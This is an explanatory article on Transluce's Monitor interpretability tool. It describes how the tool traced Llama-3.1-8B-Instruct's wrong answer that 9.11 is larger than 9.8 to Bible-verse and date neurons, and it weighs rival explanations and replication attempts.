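# Transluce's 9.8 versus 9.11 case: tracing a model's error to Bible-verse and date neurons

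## The 9.8 versus 9.11 error and the tool used to study it

In 2024, many large language models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. That October, Transluce, a newly founded research lab, used this mistake to demonstrate Monitor, an interface for inspecting the inner workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Transluce reported that parts of the model associated with Bible verses, dates and the September 11 attacks contributed to the wrong answer. It also found that the model compared numbers more accurately when such parts were switched off.

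Transluce is a nonprofit lab. Its co-founder and chief executive is the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, according to SCAI's biographical page *Jacob STEINHARDT*. *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter, describes the lab's purpose as building "open, scalable technology for understanding AI systems".

### The error

As a decimal, 9.8 equals 9.80, and 80 hundredths are more than 11 hundredths, so 9.8 is larger than 9.11 by 0.69. The mistake is to treat the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers and compare 8 with 11.

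In other settings that reading is correct. In American dates, 9/11 (September 11) comes after 9/8 (September 8), and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 8. Software versions work the same way, as Zhu (2025) points out in *9.9 vs 9.11*: version 9.10 follows 9.9, so 9.11 is newer than 9.8. The web text that a model is trained on includes all of these notations. The digits alone don't show which one the user means, but the word "bigger" should, since people hardly ever call one Bible verse bigger than another.

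The error became famous in July 2024, in a version that compared 9.11 with 9.9. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) traces the story to a Chinese televised singing contest, in which Sun Nan beat Chanté Moore by 13.8% of the online vote to 13.11%. Some viewers joked that the loser had the larger number, and one suggested asking an AI. Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, spread the test on X. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's model all said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* (Zhang, 2024) reports that eight of 12 popular models got it wrong.

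These tests were informal, and the chatbots' answers varied. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) listed ByteDance's Doubao among the chatbots confused by the question, but The Star quoted a correct answer from it the same day. TechNode also reported that ChatGPT and Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value". This may mean that the models could compare decimals but had taken the question to be about something else, though the evidence is weak because chatbots often change an answer when a user questions it.

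Most newer models get the question right. In Opper's *Which number is larger?*, an AI vendor's undated poll that includes models released in 2026, 41 of 48 answers correctly chose 9.9 over 9.11, including those from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The seven wrong answers came mostly from old or small models. They included answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the model Transluce studied, and its larger relative Llama 3.3 70B. One answer per model is weak evidence about any single model. Mistral Small, which appears twice in the poll, was right once and wrong once.

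Reasoning step by step does not always help a small model. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, a 2025 paper on training models to use calculators and search engines, includes an example in which Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.8 and 9.11. The model correctly notes that the whole-number parts are equal, but then reasons that 11 is greater than 8 and picks 9.11 as the larger number.

A similar error also appeared in a much stronger model. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user gave several models the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11 fifty times each. The version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first solved it 4 times, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning solved it 47 times. The user also found that the non-reasoning version's success rate rose from roughly 10% to roughly 45% when the same text was on one line instead of three. This dependence on prompt format matters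 for any attempt to explain the error.

The error is not typical of the best current models, though it may not be solved everywhere. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still gives 9.11 > 9.9 as an example of how state-of-the-art models fail. The survey tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 but reports no separate result for that pair, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered it correctly for Opper.

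### Neurons and their descriptions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ni notes that 9.11 often becomes three tokens: "9", "." and "11". For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), each of which adds to those numbers. The model then converts the last token's final list into a probability for each token that could come next.

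Every layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and a neuron is one hidden unit in that block. The neuron computes a single number, called its activation, from the token's current list of numbers. It then multiplies a fixed pattern by the activation and adds the result to the list. Setting the activation to zero while the model runs therefore switches the neuron off, which researchers also call zero ablation. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 458,752 neurons.

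In Llama the activation is a product of two terms:

activation = SiLU(a · x) × (b · x)

Here x is the token's list as it enters the block, and a and b are the neuron's trained weights. SiLU(u) is u / (1 + exp(−u)), which is close to zero when u is very negative and close to u when u is large. If a · x is 2 and b · x is −1, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −1.76. Activations can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can correspond to different content. One neuron in the model has its most negative activations on text about Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

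People can't interpret numbers like these just by looking at them, and nobody could examine half a million neurons by hand. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a Transluce paper published alongside Monitor, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used AI models to describe the neurons instead. They built a database of short descriptions of the kinds of input that activate each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in both the positive and negative directions. They took the basic method from Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much older GPT-2.

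The team first collected example texts for each neuron. They ran the model over a million real chatbot conversations and a large sample of web pages, cut into snippets of at most 95 tokens, and recorded the snippets that activated each neuron most strongly. The web snippets also began with the opening markers of Llama's chat format, so that the model processed them as if a user had typed them.

The next step used an explainer, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that the team had fine-tuned to describe neurons. The explainer received 10 to 20 of a neuron's top snippets, with the tokens that activated the neuron in double braces, and wrote a description. It made 25 attempts per neuron and direction, with a varying selection of snippets, because a single attempt is often poor.

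Choi and colleagues then used a scorer to pick the best of the 25 descriptions. The scorer, which they call a simulator, was a fine-tuned Llama model. It was given only a description and a text, and it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, from 0 to 10. The team compared these predictions with the neuron's actual activations on 25 new snippets, 20 on which it fired strongly and 5 chosen at random. A description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The random snippets lower the scores of vague descriptions, because a description that fits almost any text leads the scorer to predict firing where there is none.

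Candidate descriptions for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

To judge overall quality, Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions with a human expert's on 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert was one of the paper's authors, had outscored three other annotators beforehand, and could use the scorer to revise each description. The automated descriptions still scored higher on average, 0.61 to 0.55, and did better on 75 of the 100 neurons. Because the team had trained the scorer on machine-written descriptions, it might have favoured their style, so they repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The automated descriptions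 again scored higher, but by a smaller margin, 0.38 to 0.34. The ranking was therefore the same with both scorers, but the scores themselves depend considerably on which scorer is used, and even 0.61 leaves much of a neuron's behaviour unpredicted.

The database cost about $21,000, or roughly 4.6 cents per neuron. The descriptions cost $15,951, and the computing time to score them cost $5,174. Transluce has published the explainer and scorer models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and its code for describing and steering a model's features on GitHub.

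Many researchers would not have started with neurons, because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and a one-line description may cover only one of them. A common alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of cleaner features. Choi and colleagues argue that well-described neurons are already useful for understanding a model and don't require this extra training.

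### How Monitor works

Meng and colleagues introduced the tool in *Monitor* (October 2024), a Transluce technical demonstration. A user asks Llama a question, gets an answer, and then looks at a ranked list of neurons with their descriptions.

Monitor offers two rankings. Ranking by activation puts the neurons that fire most strongly at the top, and so gives an impression of which concepts are active in the model as it handles the text. But a neuron can fire strongly and have no bearing on the answer. For that reason the user can instead choose a token in the model's output and rank by attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron's activation raised the probability of that token. The formula is short:

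attribution = e × ∂z/∂e

The neuron's activation is e, and the output token's log probability is z. The derivative ∂z/∂e is the rate at which z changes when e changes slightly and everything else in the input stays the same.

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and the derivative is 0.15. The attribution is 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.30, so switching the neuron off should lower z by about 0.30. This multiplies the token's probability by exp(−0.30), or about 0.74, so a 60% chance would fall to about 44%. If the derivative were −0.15, the attribution would be −0.30, and the neuron would be lowering the token's probability.

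The result is approximate because the calculation assumes that the slope at the present activation stays the same all the way down to zero, while in a real model it can change along the way. The approximation is faster than switching neurons off one at a time, which would take a separate run for each. One backward pass through the model, the same operation that developers use in training, gives the derivatives for all the neurons at once.

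A ranked list of neurons is still a lot to read, and its entries come in no thematic order. Monitor's AI linter tidies it up. The name comes from programming, where a linter is a program that flags suspicious passages in code. It works on the important neurons in four steps:

1. It filters the list and shortens the descriptions that remain, so that wording and stray examples do not get in the way of comparing them.
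2. It converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. It groups neurons whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.6, and keeps only groups with three or more members.
4. It reports to the user the clusters that look out of place for the question.

In another hypothetical case, neurons described as "Bible verses", "chapter and verse citations" and "names of biblical books" would probably form one cluster, while a lone neuron for cooking terms would be left out. If the question were about arithmetic, the Bible cluster would look odd. It may be a spurious concept, one that is active in the model despite being irrelevant to the question and that pushes the answer the wrong way. The linter can only suggest this, and Choi and colleagues report from pilot experiments that it sometimes fails to bring up informative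 clusters.

The user can then steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by setting chosen activations to higher or lower values. Setting them to zero switches the neurons off. The user can select neurons by typing a phrase such as "Bible verses", and Monitor finds the 500 neurons, a little over one in a thousand, whose descriptions in the database best match it. Monitor then holds their activations at the chosen setting while Llama answers the question again.

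This is an actual intervention, whereas attribution only estimates the effect of one. If the answer changes, those 500 neurons together affected it. But Monitor chooses them by how well their descriptions match the phrase, so the set can include neurons that had almost no attribution for the original answer. It also always chooses 500, regardless of how many neurons the phrase fits.

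## Transluce's evidence that Bible-verse and date neurons cause the error

Meng and colleagues first asked Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, and it answered 9.11. They used Monitor to look for a cause, then changed the model's activations to see whether the answer would change. Finally, they tested the same kind of change on 1,280 similar questions.

### From one wrong answer to a suspect

The first ranking, by activation, showed one cluster of neurons related to the September 11 attacks and another related to gravity. These topics match the two numbers, since the attacks happened on 9/11 and a falling object near the Earth's surface accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared.

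Neither topic has any bearing on which decimal is larger, so either could have been a spurious concept. But it is hard to see how gravity would push the model towards 9.11, since if anything it should favour 9.8. A list of active concepts can't show which of them caused the error.

Meng and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons by attribution. Both possible answers start with "9" and a decimal point, so "11" is the natural output token to use. This ranking added a cluster on Bible verses.

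A cluster can be missing from the first list and still matter in the second. In an example with invented numbers, a gravity neuron has an activation of 5 and a derivative of 0.01, so its attribution is 0.05. A Bible neuron has an activation of only 0.8 but a derivative of 0.2, so its attribution is 0.16. The Bible neuron fires less than a sixth as strongly but contributes more than three times as much to the answer.

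Meng and colleagues switched off the neurons whose descriptions best matched "bible verses", and then those that best matched "terrorist attacks". After this, Llama gave the right answer, 9.8.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), a later paper on the same mistake, cites Monitor as an example of "simple correlational observability". That is a fair description of the activation ranking, which shows only what is active when the model gets the question wrong, but not of the intervention, which changed the model's answer by changing only the chosen activations while keeping the prompt and weights the same.

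Still, this was a single question. If Llama gave the two answers nearly equal probability, almost any disturbance might have switched it to the right one.

### The test on 1,280 questions

To test whether the effect was general, Meng and colleagues built comparisons between X.Y and X.Z, with X from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. This gives 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 pairs, such as 14.7 and 14.12. They put each pair into two question templates in both orders, which made 320 × 2 × 2 = 1,280 questions.

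In every question, Z is larger than Y as a whole number but X.Z is the smaller decimal, so a model that consistently compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would get every question wrong. Asking in both orders controls for any tendency to pick whichever number comes first (or last), since a model that did only that would score exactly 50%.

Only 16 of the 1,280 questions in the set contain the number 9.11, and only four compare it with 9.8. Direct associations between 9.11 and the September 11 attacks are therefore unlikely to explain much of the result.

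The table gives the accuracy under each condition. The counts are calculated from rounded percentages, so each could be off by about six.

| Neurons switched off | Accuracy | Right answers out of 1,280 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | about 704 |
| 500 chosen at random | 54–57% | about 691–730 |
| 500 matching a concept that the linter surfaced | 55–76% | about 704–973 |
| 500 matching Bible verses | 76% | about 973 |
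| Bible verses, dates and phone versions combined | 77% or 79% | about 986 or 1,011 |

With no neurons switched off, Llama did little better than guessing, which would yield about 640 right answers. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons cut the number of wrong answers by nearly half, from about 576 to 307. This is a net change, so some answers that had been right may have become wrong.

Switching off any 500 neurons might shift the model's answers, so the random sets are an important comparison. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons hardly changed accuracy, and even the best random set produced about 243 fewer right answers than the Bible-verse set. The improvement therefore depended on which neurons Meng and colleagues switched off, and choosing them by description found ones that affected accuracy.

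The results for the other concepts are more mixed. The linter had flagged all of them as possibly relevant. Intervening on Bible verses gave the highest accuracy, but at the bottom of the range accuracy stayed at 55%, the same as with no intervention. A cluster that looks out of place is therefore worth investigating, but it may not contribute to the error.

Meng and colleagues report 79% in their chart and 77% in their text for the combined set of Bible verses, dates and phone versions. The difference is about 25 questions and doesn't affect the main finding. With either figure, adding dates and phone versions improved on Bible verses alone by only one to three percentage points, possibly because the sets overlap. The description of a neuron that fires on pairs of small numbers with a mark between them could plausibly mention verses, dates or versions, depending on which example texts the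 explainer was given.

### The chapter-and-verse hypothesis

Transluce proposes that Llama partly processes 9.8 and 9.11 as Bible verse references. Verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, so the model could easily treat 9.11 as the bigger number.

Spelled out in terms of the model's workings, the hypothesis has three parts:

1. The tokens of 9.8 and 9.11 activate neurons that normally respond to chapter-and-verse references.
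2. Those neurons pass on information from a setting in which 11 follows 8.
3. Later layers use this information when they compare the two numbers, which raises the probability of "11" in the answer.

The attribution ranking supports the first part of the chain and the overall effect on the answer, and the intervention supports that effect more directly. The evidence for the middle part is weaker because nobody observed the neurons encoding verse order, which is only inferred from their descriptions.

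The hypothesis fits the wider test well. Several books of the Bible have more than 20 chapters, so all 320 pairs could be verse references, and in each pair the later verse is the smaller decimal. Most of the pairs could also be dates. There is no 14th month, but in countries that put the day first, 14.7 is 14 July and 14.12 is 14 December, so the later date is again the smaller decimal.

Choi and colleagues report that experiments with Monitor found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. They suggest that such neurons may be polysemantic and "misfire" as a result, and that observing them could give insight into low-level sources of error. On this view, a decimal comparison activates neurons that are useful for reading verse references, and their output interferes with the calculation even if Llama doesn't treat the whole question as being about scripture.

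Biblical neurons show up in this case partly because Llama has so many of them. Of the roughly 917,000 neuron descriptions in the database, two for each neuron, 3,990 concern the Bible, or about one in 230. That is a lot for a single book, but perhaps not surprising given how much of the web consists of translations, sermons, commentaries and study guides that quote it by chapter and verse.

Meng and colleagues found that software versions, the popular guess before Transluce published its results, mattered less than Bible verses. The number of neurons may also help explain this. A search for "bible verses" can fill all 500 of Monitor's places from thousands of candidates. If fewer neurons respond to version numbers, fewer can contribute to the wrong answer, and a search for version numbers will fill some of its places with neurons only loosely related to the topic. Versions may still contribute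 to the error, and phone versions were in the combined set that scored highest.

The Bible explanation soon spread beyond interpretability researchers. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, repeated it in February 2025 in his video lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. He said that he hadn't read the paper and was passing on what the team had told him, and that the phenomenon was "not fully understood". He demonstrated the error on ChatGPT, with 9.9 in place of 9.8. Transluce's evidence comes from neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so ChatGPT could be making the same mistake for a different reason.

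### A debugging procedure

The case was also meant to demonstrate a way of working. Programmers who find a bug don't usually start by rewriting the program. They make the bug happen again, narrow down where it comes from, change that part and check that the change works in general. Transluce's investigation applies the same routine to a language model, and it can be set out in six steps:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** Find a prompt on which the model reliably gives the wrong answer. Here it was the question about 9.8 and 9.11.
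2. **Attribute.** Choose the token that makes the answer wrong and rank the neurons by their attribution for it. Activation alone had pointed to gravity and the September 11 attacks.
3. **Name a suspect concept.** Read the descriptions of the important neurons, with the linter's help, and look for a theme that doesn't belong. Bible verses are an odd thing to find in arithmetic.
4. **Intervene.** Switch off neurons that match the concept and ask the question again.
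5. **Widen the test.** Write many questions with the same structure and measure accuracy with and without the intervention.
6. **Compare with controls.** Switch off equally many neurons chosen at random, and try other concepts, to see whether the suspect does better than they do.

The last two steps provide the most convincing evidence. After step 4, Transluce knew only that one answer had changed. The remaining steps showed that the effect extended to numbers with no connection to September 11, and that removing an arbitrary set of 500 neurons would not have produced it.

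At least one outside user has followed the first part of the routine on a different error. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a reader says they had tried for some time to debug letter-counting mistakes with sparse autoencoders before turning to Monitor. The reader asked Llama how many rs there are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

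As in the decimal case, a short string has a second meaning, neurons for that meaning become active, and the answer improves without those neurons. But the comment covers one prompt and reports no random controls, so it stops at step 4. It is stronger evidence that the tool is easy to use than that rupees caused the mistake. Choi and colleagues also say that people using Monitor have found previously unknown spurious correlations behind known failures of the model.

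The usual alternative is to fine-tune the model on decimal comparisons with the right answers. This might well raise accuracy above 79%, but the developer wouldn't learn why the model had been wrong, and changing the weights could affect behaviour on other tasks. Choi and colleagues instead aim to trace a behaviour to the model's internal representations and then, with luck, fix it by "intervening on or disabling the components that are responsible".

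In the decimal case, this required no new training examples and no permanent change to the model. The user can undo the intervention by letting the neurons run normally again. Because the neuron descriptions already exist, testing another possible cause takes little more than typing another phrase. Researchers can also make predictions from a named cause. If verse references cause the error on 9.8 and 9.11, the model should also have trouble with 14.7 and 14.12, and should do better on such pairs with the same neurons off. Meng and colleagues found this across the set as a whole.

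This evidence depends on neurons being a sensible unit of analysis, which many researchers doubted in 2024. Later work from Transluce gives some support for using them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. On a grammar task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, while Monitor switches off five times as many for a single phrase.

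## Other explanations of the error and attempts to repeat the finding

Transluce's explanation assumes that Llama somehow represents 9.8 and 9.11, and points to neurons that push the comparison the wrong way. Other researchers have studied how models represent and compare numbers. Sandoval has argued that the wording around the question decides the answer.

### How models represent numbers

Ni's rival explanation is that tokenization causes the error by splitting 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". Tokens carry no built-in information about size, so on this view the model just compares the last ones, and 11 is greater than 8.

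Tokenization can't be the whole cause. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models split numbers into single digits, so they never receive "11" as one token. Yet in the example described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B picked 9.11 over 9.8, saying that 11 is greater than 8. In Transluce's test, switching off neurons in Llama raised accuracy without changing its tokens.

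A more detailed proposal is that models store numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that models' arithmetic errors often look like misread digits. For example, the sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Transluce's model, pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. A model that compared the numbers by size should rarely make mistakes when the hundreds digit differs, because the gap is at least 100. Llama's error rate was 6% when the units digit differed, 3% for the tens digit and 8% for the hundreds digit.

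To look for the digits inside the model, they trained probes, which are small separate models that try to read some quantity off the main model's internal numbers. Each probe treated a digit t as a point on a circle:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Levy and Geva read each digit from its position on a circle, where 9 sits next to 0. This recovered the whole number 91% of the time, while a probe that read the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time. They also moved a digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should, for example, turn 375 into 325. Llama then gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. The digit representations seem to have some causal role, though the model probably represents the number in other ways too.

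Sandoval cites Levy and Geva's work to explain the decimal error, but it gives that explanation limited support. Storing 11 as two separate 1s should, if anything, help the model, because the correct comparison is between 8 tenths and 1 tenth. The error appears only if the model aligns the digits from the right, as it would for whole numbers. Levy and Geva left fractions to future work, so their results don't show how Llama aligns the digits of decimals. The model could easily store numbers digit by digit and still make the error as Transluce describes, with verse and date neurons favouring the whole-number alignment.

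Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found that models mix up two readings of the same digits, as a quantity and as a string of characters. They asked six models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then compared the ratings with the numbers' difference in size on a roughly logarithmic scale and with their edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. By edit distance, 200 is closer to 100 (one change) than to 199 (three changes).

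On average, size alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together 73%. When the prompt marked the numbers as strings, the figure for edit distance rose to 31%. When it marked them as integers, the figure fell to about 16%, so context reduced the interference but didn't remove it.

This is the number-representation account closest to Transluce's, because verse references and dates also treat digits as something other than a quantity. It would help to explain why some chatbots corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value". But the edit distance between 9.8 and 9.11 is two changes in either direction, so interference of this kind should make the answers unreliable without favouring 9.11. A bias towards 9.11 would have to come from something with its own order, such as verses or dates.

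Another possible explanation is that Llama represents the correct ranking internally but fails to use it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven small open models on questions in mixed notation, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states picked the larger number with over 90% accuracy, while the models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier scored 94.8% and the model's own answers 55.1%. The comparison somewhat favored the classifiers, which were trained on the task, while the models got a single example.

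The 55% is close to Llama's starting accuracy in Transluce's test, but the tasks are different. Yuchi and colleagues report that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Transluce's result unless few or none of those same-notation pairs were like 9.8 and 9.11.

If the gap extends to such decimals, a classifier should be able to read from Llama's internal states that 9.8 is bigger, even while Llama answers 9.11. This would fit Transluce's account well, because the spurious neurons could be preventing Llama from using the right ranking in its answer. A researcher could train the classifier on Transluce's questions, but would have to add pairs such as 9.1 and 9.12, where the longer number is larger. Otherwise the classifier could score perfectly by always picking the shorter number.

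Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o correctly explained how to compare decimals but still called 9.11 larger than 9.9. Zhang argues that the models' architecture and training separate the ability to explain a procedure from the ability to carry it out, and that more scale or data won't fix this. That claim has held up poorly, since most newer models get the question right and ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on Yuchi and colleagues' comparisons from 55% to 96% without changing its architecture.

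The most complete account of how a model compares numbers comes from Hindupur and colleagues, who published their study in September 2026. They traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two whole numbers. Part of the mechanism is attention, the component of each layer that moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The model proceeds in four steps:

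1. It encodes the size of each number along a single direction in its internal space, like a position on a line.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's position to the second number's token.
3. The model adds the two encodings, which gives a point on a plane: x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂). Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, f₁ and f₂ convert them to positions, and v₁ and v₂ are the two directions.
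4. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a verdict.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this by copying internal states from one run into another. When they copied states from a run comparing 60 and 10 into a run comparing 3 and 10, the model answered 3. It had stored that the first number was larger, rather than the value 60.

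If Llama works in a similar way, the decimal error could arise at the first step, where the model may place 9.11 too far along the line, or at the last step, in the neurons that compare the numbers. Bible-verse and date neurons could interfere at either step. The part of Transluce's hypothesis with the least evidence is that these neurons pass on information about order. Researchers could test this by switching the neurons off and checking whether 9.11 moves along the line.

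But the study used only two-digit whole numbers at least 10 apart. It shows that these components are enough to change Qwen's answer, but it doesn't show that Qwen needs them. Llama may not use the same mechanism. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) gave six models questions such as whether 1923 is greater than 1987. The Qwen models concentrated the comparison in a few attention heads, while in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread more widely. Llama still got 98.1% of the questions right, so its trouble with 9.8 and 9.11 is not a general inability to compare numbers.

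### The prompt format

Sandoval studied the original question in the same model Transluce used and diagnosed the error differently. Llama answered 9.11 when the question was in its official chat format or between "Q:" and "A:", but it answered 9.8 when the question simply ended in "Answer:".

Sandoval then tried to repair the failing runs by copying in parts of the working one. Copying a whole layer's state produced gibberish. Copying just the attention output worked at layer 10 and no other layer, and Llama then answered 9.8 in the "Q:" and "A:" format. Copying in the opposite direction made the working format fail. Sandoval also reports that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads are enough, that seven are too few, and that odd-numbered heads never help.

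An effect of format is plausible, given how much the layout of an equation affected GPT-5 in the forum user's test. But this paper's statistics make its evidence look much stronger than it is. Sandoval reports 1,000 trials for each main result, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7–100% for the repair. The trials used a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most probable token, so they amount to one run repeated 1,000 times. The finding about formats therefore rests on three prompts and three answers.

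Such runs should also agree with each other, but the reported error rate for the chat format is 95% in one place and 100% in another. Sandoval also ran other models ten times each for comparison and reports error rates such as 85% and 25%, which ten runs can't produce.

Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers:

| Pair | Ending in "Answer:" | "Q:" and "A:" | "Q:" and "A:" after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
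| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong |

Sandoval describes four of the five as successes, but only two pairs show the error, and the repair fixed one of them. The results also don't quite fit the other explanations. A model that compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would get all five pairs wrong, because the smaller number in each pair has more of those digits. 3:4 and 3:25 also work as well as verse references as 9:8 and 9:11 do. The results are only weak evidence against Transluce's explanation, though, because Llama got about half of the questions in the larger test right with nothing switched off.

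The paper's main text reports that the "Q:" and "A:" format fails every time, but an appendix presents it as the one that succeeds every time. The appendix prints the prompt on one line, while the exact template given later has a line break before "A:". The line break might explain the different results, but a writing error seems more likely.

The claim about even and odd heads needs especially strong evidence because attention heads have no natural order. A layer adds up its heads' contributions, so swapping heads 2 and 3, along with their weights, would turn an even head into an odd one without changing the model's output. Two other models also don't follow the pattern. The heads that Bhardia and colleagues found most important for comparison were 5 and 7 in a layer of Qwen2.5-3B, and 1 and 11 in a layer of Qwen3-1.7B.

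Sandoval's own evidence for the split is hard to believe as described. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each, would take about 6.5 million runs. Sandoval reports a total computing time of four to five hours, with the model handling one prompt at a time, so it would have had to complete more than 360 runs a second. A figure caption also lists a 100% success rate for each even head on its own, although according to the text any seven of them together fail.

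Sandoval places the point of no return at layer 25, where the token "9" becomes the most likely next token in the working format. But 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with "9", so a rise in that token's probability can't show which answer the model will give.

The paper's most relevant result for Transluce's case is a failed attempt at steering. Sandoval ran Monitor's code to see which neurons fired on 9.11, and picked eight that were more active in the failing format than in the working one. Sandoval then pushed their activations towards the values from the working format, by up to ten times the difference, but this never corrected the answer. Sandoval concludes that the same neurons contribute to both right and wrong answers, so steering away from one damages the other.

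The result doesn't support such a broad conclusion or contradict Transluce. Meng and colleagues switched off 500 neurons chosen by description, while Sandoval adjusted eight chosen by activation, the ranking that had led Transluce to gravity. The differences between formats were also tiny. One of the larger ones was a rise from 1.68 to 1.80.

If the format effect is real, it could be part of the same causal chain as Transluce's neurons. Attention in layer 10 could carry information about the format to the tokens of the two numbers, and neurons in later layers would then respond differently. The chapter-and-verse hypothesis alone doesn't explain why the format would matter, because 9.8 looks equally like a verse in all three prompts. Measuring the Bible-verse neurons under each format would help settle this. Sandoval lists activations in two formats for ten neurons but doesn't give the neurons'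 descriptions. No corrected version of the paper or published reply is known, though one may exist.

### The state of replication

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the 1,280-question test, with either neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Sandoval came closest, but didn't use Transluce's question set or switch off the Bible-verse neurons Transluce identified.

A user who commented under Transluce's launch letter posted the "berry" case, in which suppressing rupee-related neurons corrected a letter count, and said the fix had "a similar shape" to the decimal one. The case repeats the method at most. It is a single prompt about letters, without controls, so it is no evidence about decimals. Counting can also fail for reasons other than a stray second meaning. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces errors in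 counting repeated tokens to the way information travels through the model.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), from researchers outside Transluce, applies Transluce's neuron descriptions and clusters to the model's ethical reasoning. At Transluce, Arora and colleagues reproduced another group's case study, in which a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. The case study does not bear directly on decimals.

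The experiment would not be difficult to rerun, since the model, neuron descriptions and code are public, and 1,280 short questions require little compute for a model of this size. A version with sparse autoencoder features also looks feasible. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, lists one from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that one AI model described as responding to "Bible-style verse references" and another described only as "lists and sequences". The more specific description mentions colons, so a researcher would first need to check that the feature also responds to numbers with decimal points, such as 9.8 and 9.11.

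## What switching off the neurons does and does not show

Meng and colleagues state that their write-up lacks detailed ablations and controls, and they name several weaknesses. Llama may simply be distracted by having too many active concepts, regardless of which ones. The neurons may be polysemantic, in which case "Bible verses" is a poor name for what they do. Neurons related to climbing fired on the question but didn't affect the answer. Meng and colleagues also tested the concepts on the same examples they had used to find them.

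The rise in accuracy from 55% to 76% is hard to doubt. What caused it is less clear.

### Bible verses or any active neurons

Llama might compare decimals badly because too many irrelevant neurons fire at once. In that case, silencing any large group of active neurons might help, whatever the group's theme.

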